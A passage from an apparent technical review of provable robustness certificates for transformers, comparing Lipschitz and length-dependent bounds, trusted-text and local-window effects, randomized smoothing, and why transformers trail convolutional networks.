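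The theorem doesn't give a certificate, because it considers the worst transformer on an average input, while a certificate must cover a given transformer's worst input. If the source produces a hub token with probability one in a billion, a random sequence of 1,048,576 tokens contains one about 0.1% of the time. Such rare sequences hardly affect the average, but an attacker can insert the token.

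The constants are also enormous for deep networks because they contain the factor $16^{K+1}$ for $K$ layers, which is about $4.5\times10^{15}$ for twelve layers. Increasing the context from 128 tokens to a million reduces the error bound for a surface only about 9.5-fold. Alokhina and Li leave language to future work because the words in a text are not drawn independently.

The theorems of Izzo and colleagues cover worst-case inputs, but they compare two models on the same text. For their one-layer models with rounding, there is a length $N$ such that if two models nearly agree on all texts of up to $N$ tokens, they nearly agree on all longer texts too. The proof replaces a long text with a short one in which the tokens that receive attention occur in almost the same proportions. Each model then gives almost the same output on the short text as on the long one.

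This theorem applies to one type of perturbation, replacing a word with a particular synonym wherever it occurs. This has the same effect as keeping the text the same and changing the model's vector for that word. The two models to compare are then the original and the changed one, so checking the substitution on all texts up to length $N$ would also cover every longer text. But the proven $N$ grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries contributes a factor of about $1.6\times10^{28}$, so the check is impossible in practice. The argument also fails if the attacker replaces only one occurrence of the word.

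For two layers, the required length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's attention matrices. Izzo and colleagues call this unavoidable because the first layer's sensitivity to the proportions of tokens also grows exponentially. The length-free Frobenius bound contained an exponential for the same reason. In their experiments on small synthetic tasks, the error leveled off as the test texts grew longer, and it settled at a lower value when training had included longer texts. This is encouraging for ordinary inputs, but their result for average errors assumes that long texts statistically resemble short ones. They give a counterexample in which long texts use words that never occur in short ones, and an attacker could write such a text.

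### Trusted text and local windows

An attacker often can't change the whole context. In a causal model, text before the first editable token has fixed activations in every layer. If a trusted document of about a million tokens precedes a user's message of 1,000 tokens, only the last 1,000 outputs can change, so the factor $\sqrt n$ falls from about 1,000 to 32. If the untrusted text comes first, one editable token can still become a hub for all the outputs after it, so fixing the other tokens doesn't remove the $\sqrt n$.

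Trusted text can also limit how much attention untrusted tokens receive, but only if the untrusted tokens' scores are bounded. Suppose 1,000 trusted tokens have score 0 and an attacker controls ten others. The attacker's tokens get at most 6.9% of the attention if their scores can't exceed 2, but up to 99.5% if their scores can reach 10. As with a fixed attention sink, a useful certificate would therefore have to prove that the trusted text keeps its attention weight.

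Local attention windows give a more dependable limit. If each position attends to only the latest $W$ tokens, at most $W$ positions can attend to any one token. Each column of the attention matrix then sums to at most $W$, so $\sqrt W$ replaces $\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius bound. For $W=4{,}096$ the factor is 64, compared with 1,024 for a million tokens with full attention. Each output also uses at most 4,096 keys, which is few enough for the sorting methods to handle easily but still far too many for the moment relaxation.

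After $\ell$ windowed layers, a token can influence at most $\ell(W-1)+1$ positions, which is 49,141 for twelve layers. The $\sqrt n$ in the bound for the whole stack then becomes $\sqrt{49{,}141}\approx222$. But the last output can't use anything more than 49,140 tokens back, which leaves out over 95% of a million-token context. Adding one full-attention layer makes the rest available and once again allows a hub that reaches every later position. A window never improves the max-token bound, because that bound doesn't contain the number of keys.

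### Why transformers trail convolutional networks

In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues conclude that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz designs for transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They attribute this to the product of queries and keys, which makes attention's sensitivity unbounded. They mention sequence length only when discussing the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues.

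This judgement concerns certificates from a known Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing, which the review also covers, needs no such constant. It runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added, takes a majority vote of the answers, and certifies a radius that grows with the confidence of the vote. It treats the model as a black box, so it works with any model, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and every vote needs many runs. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, a thousand runs on inputs of 922,000 tokens would cost about $18,000 for the input alone.

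The review doesn't estimate how much of the shortfall is due to length, but the bounds allow a rough estimate. Convolutional models are mostly image classifiers, so the relevant comparison is with image transformers, which read a few hundred tokens. For 196 tokens, $\sqrt n$ is 14. If one combines twelve layers in the max-token norm with $a=10$, the scores and residual connections contribute a factor of $1.3\times10^{16}$, while length contributes a factor of at most 14. Length contributes nothing when the classifier reads a single output token. It looks important only if one multiplies Frobenius bounds layer by layer, a crude method that can count the factor of 14 twelve times.

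One of the review's examples also suggests that mixing many positions doesn't by itself cause the growth. LipNeXt, an image network, replaces convolutions with a fixed shift that moves features between positions, combined with rotations of the features at each position. A shift only rearranges its input, so the layer has Lipschitz constant exactly 1 for any number of positions. A stack of twelve such layers still has constant 1, so training can concentrate on enlarging the margins. In attention, the content of the tokens determines which positions are read, so a small change to the tokens can redirect it.

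At a million tokens, length matters more, though still less than the other factors. The same twelve-layer Frobenius bound is about $1.3\times10^{19}$, and $\sqrt n$ contributes only a factor of 1,024. The language model of Newhouse and colleagues is further evidence, because its certificate doesn't contain $n$, yet holding its bound to 10 still reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.
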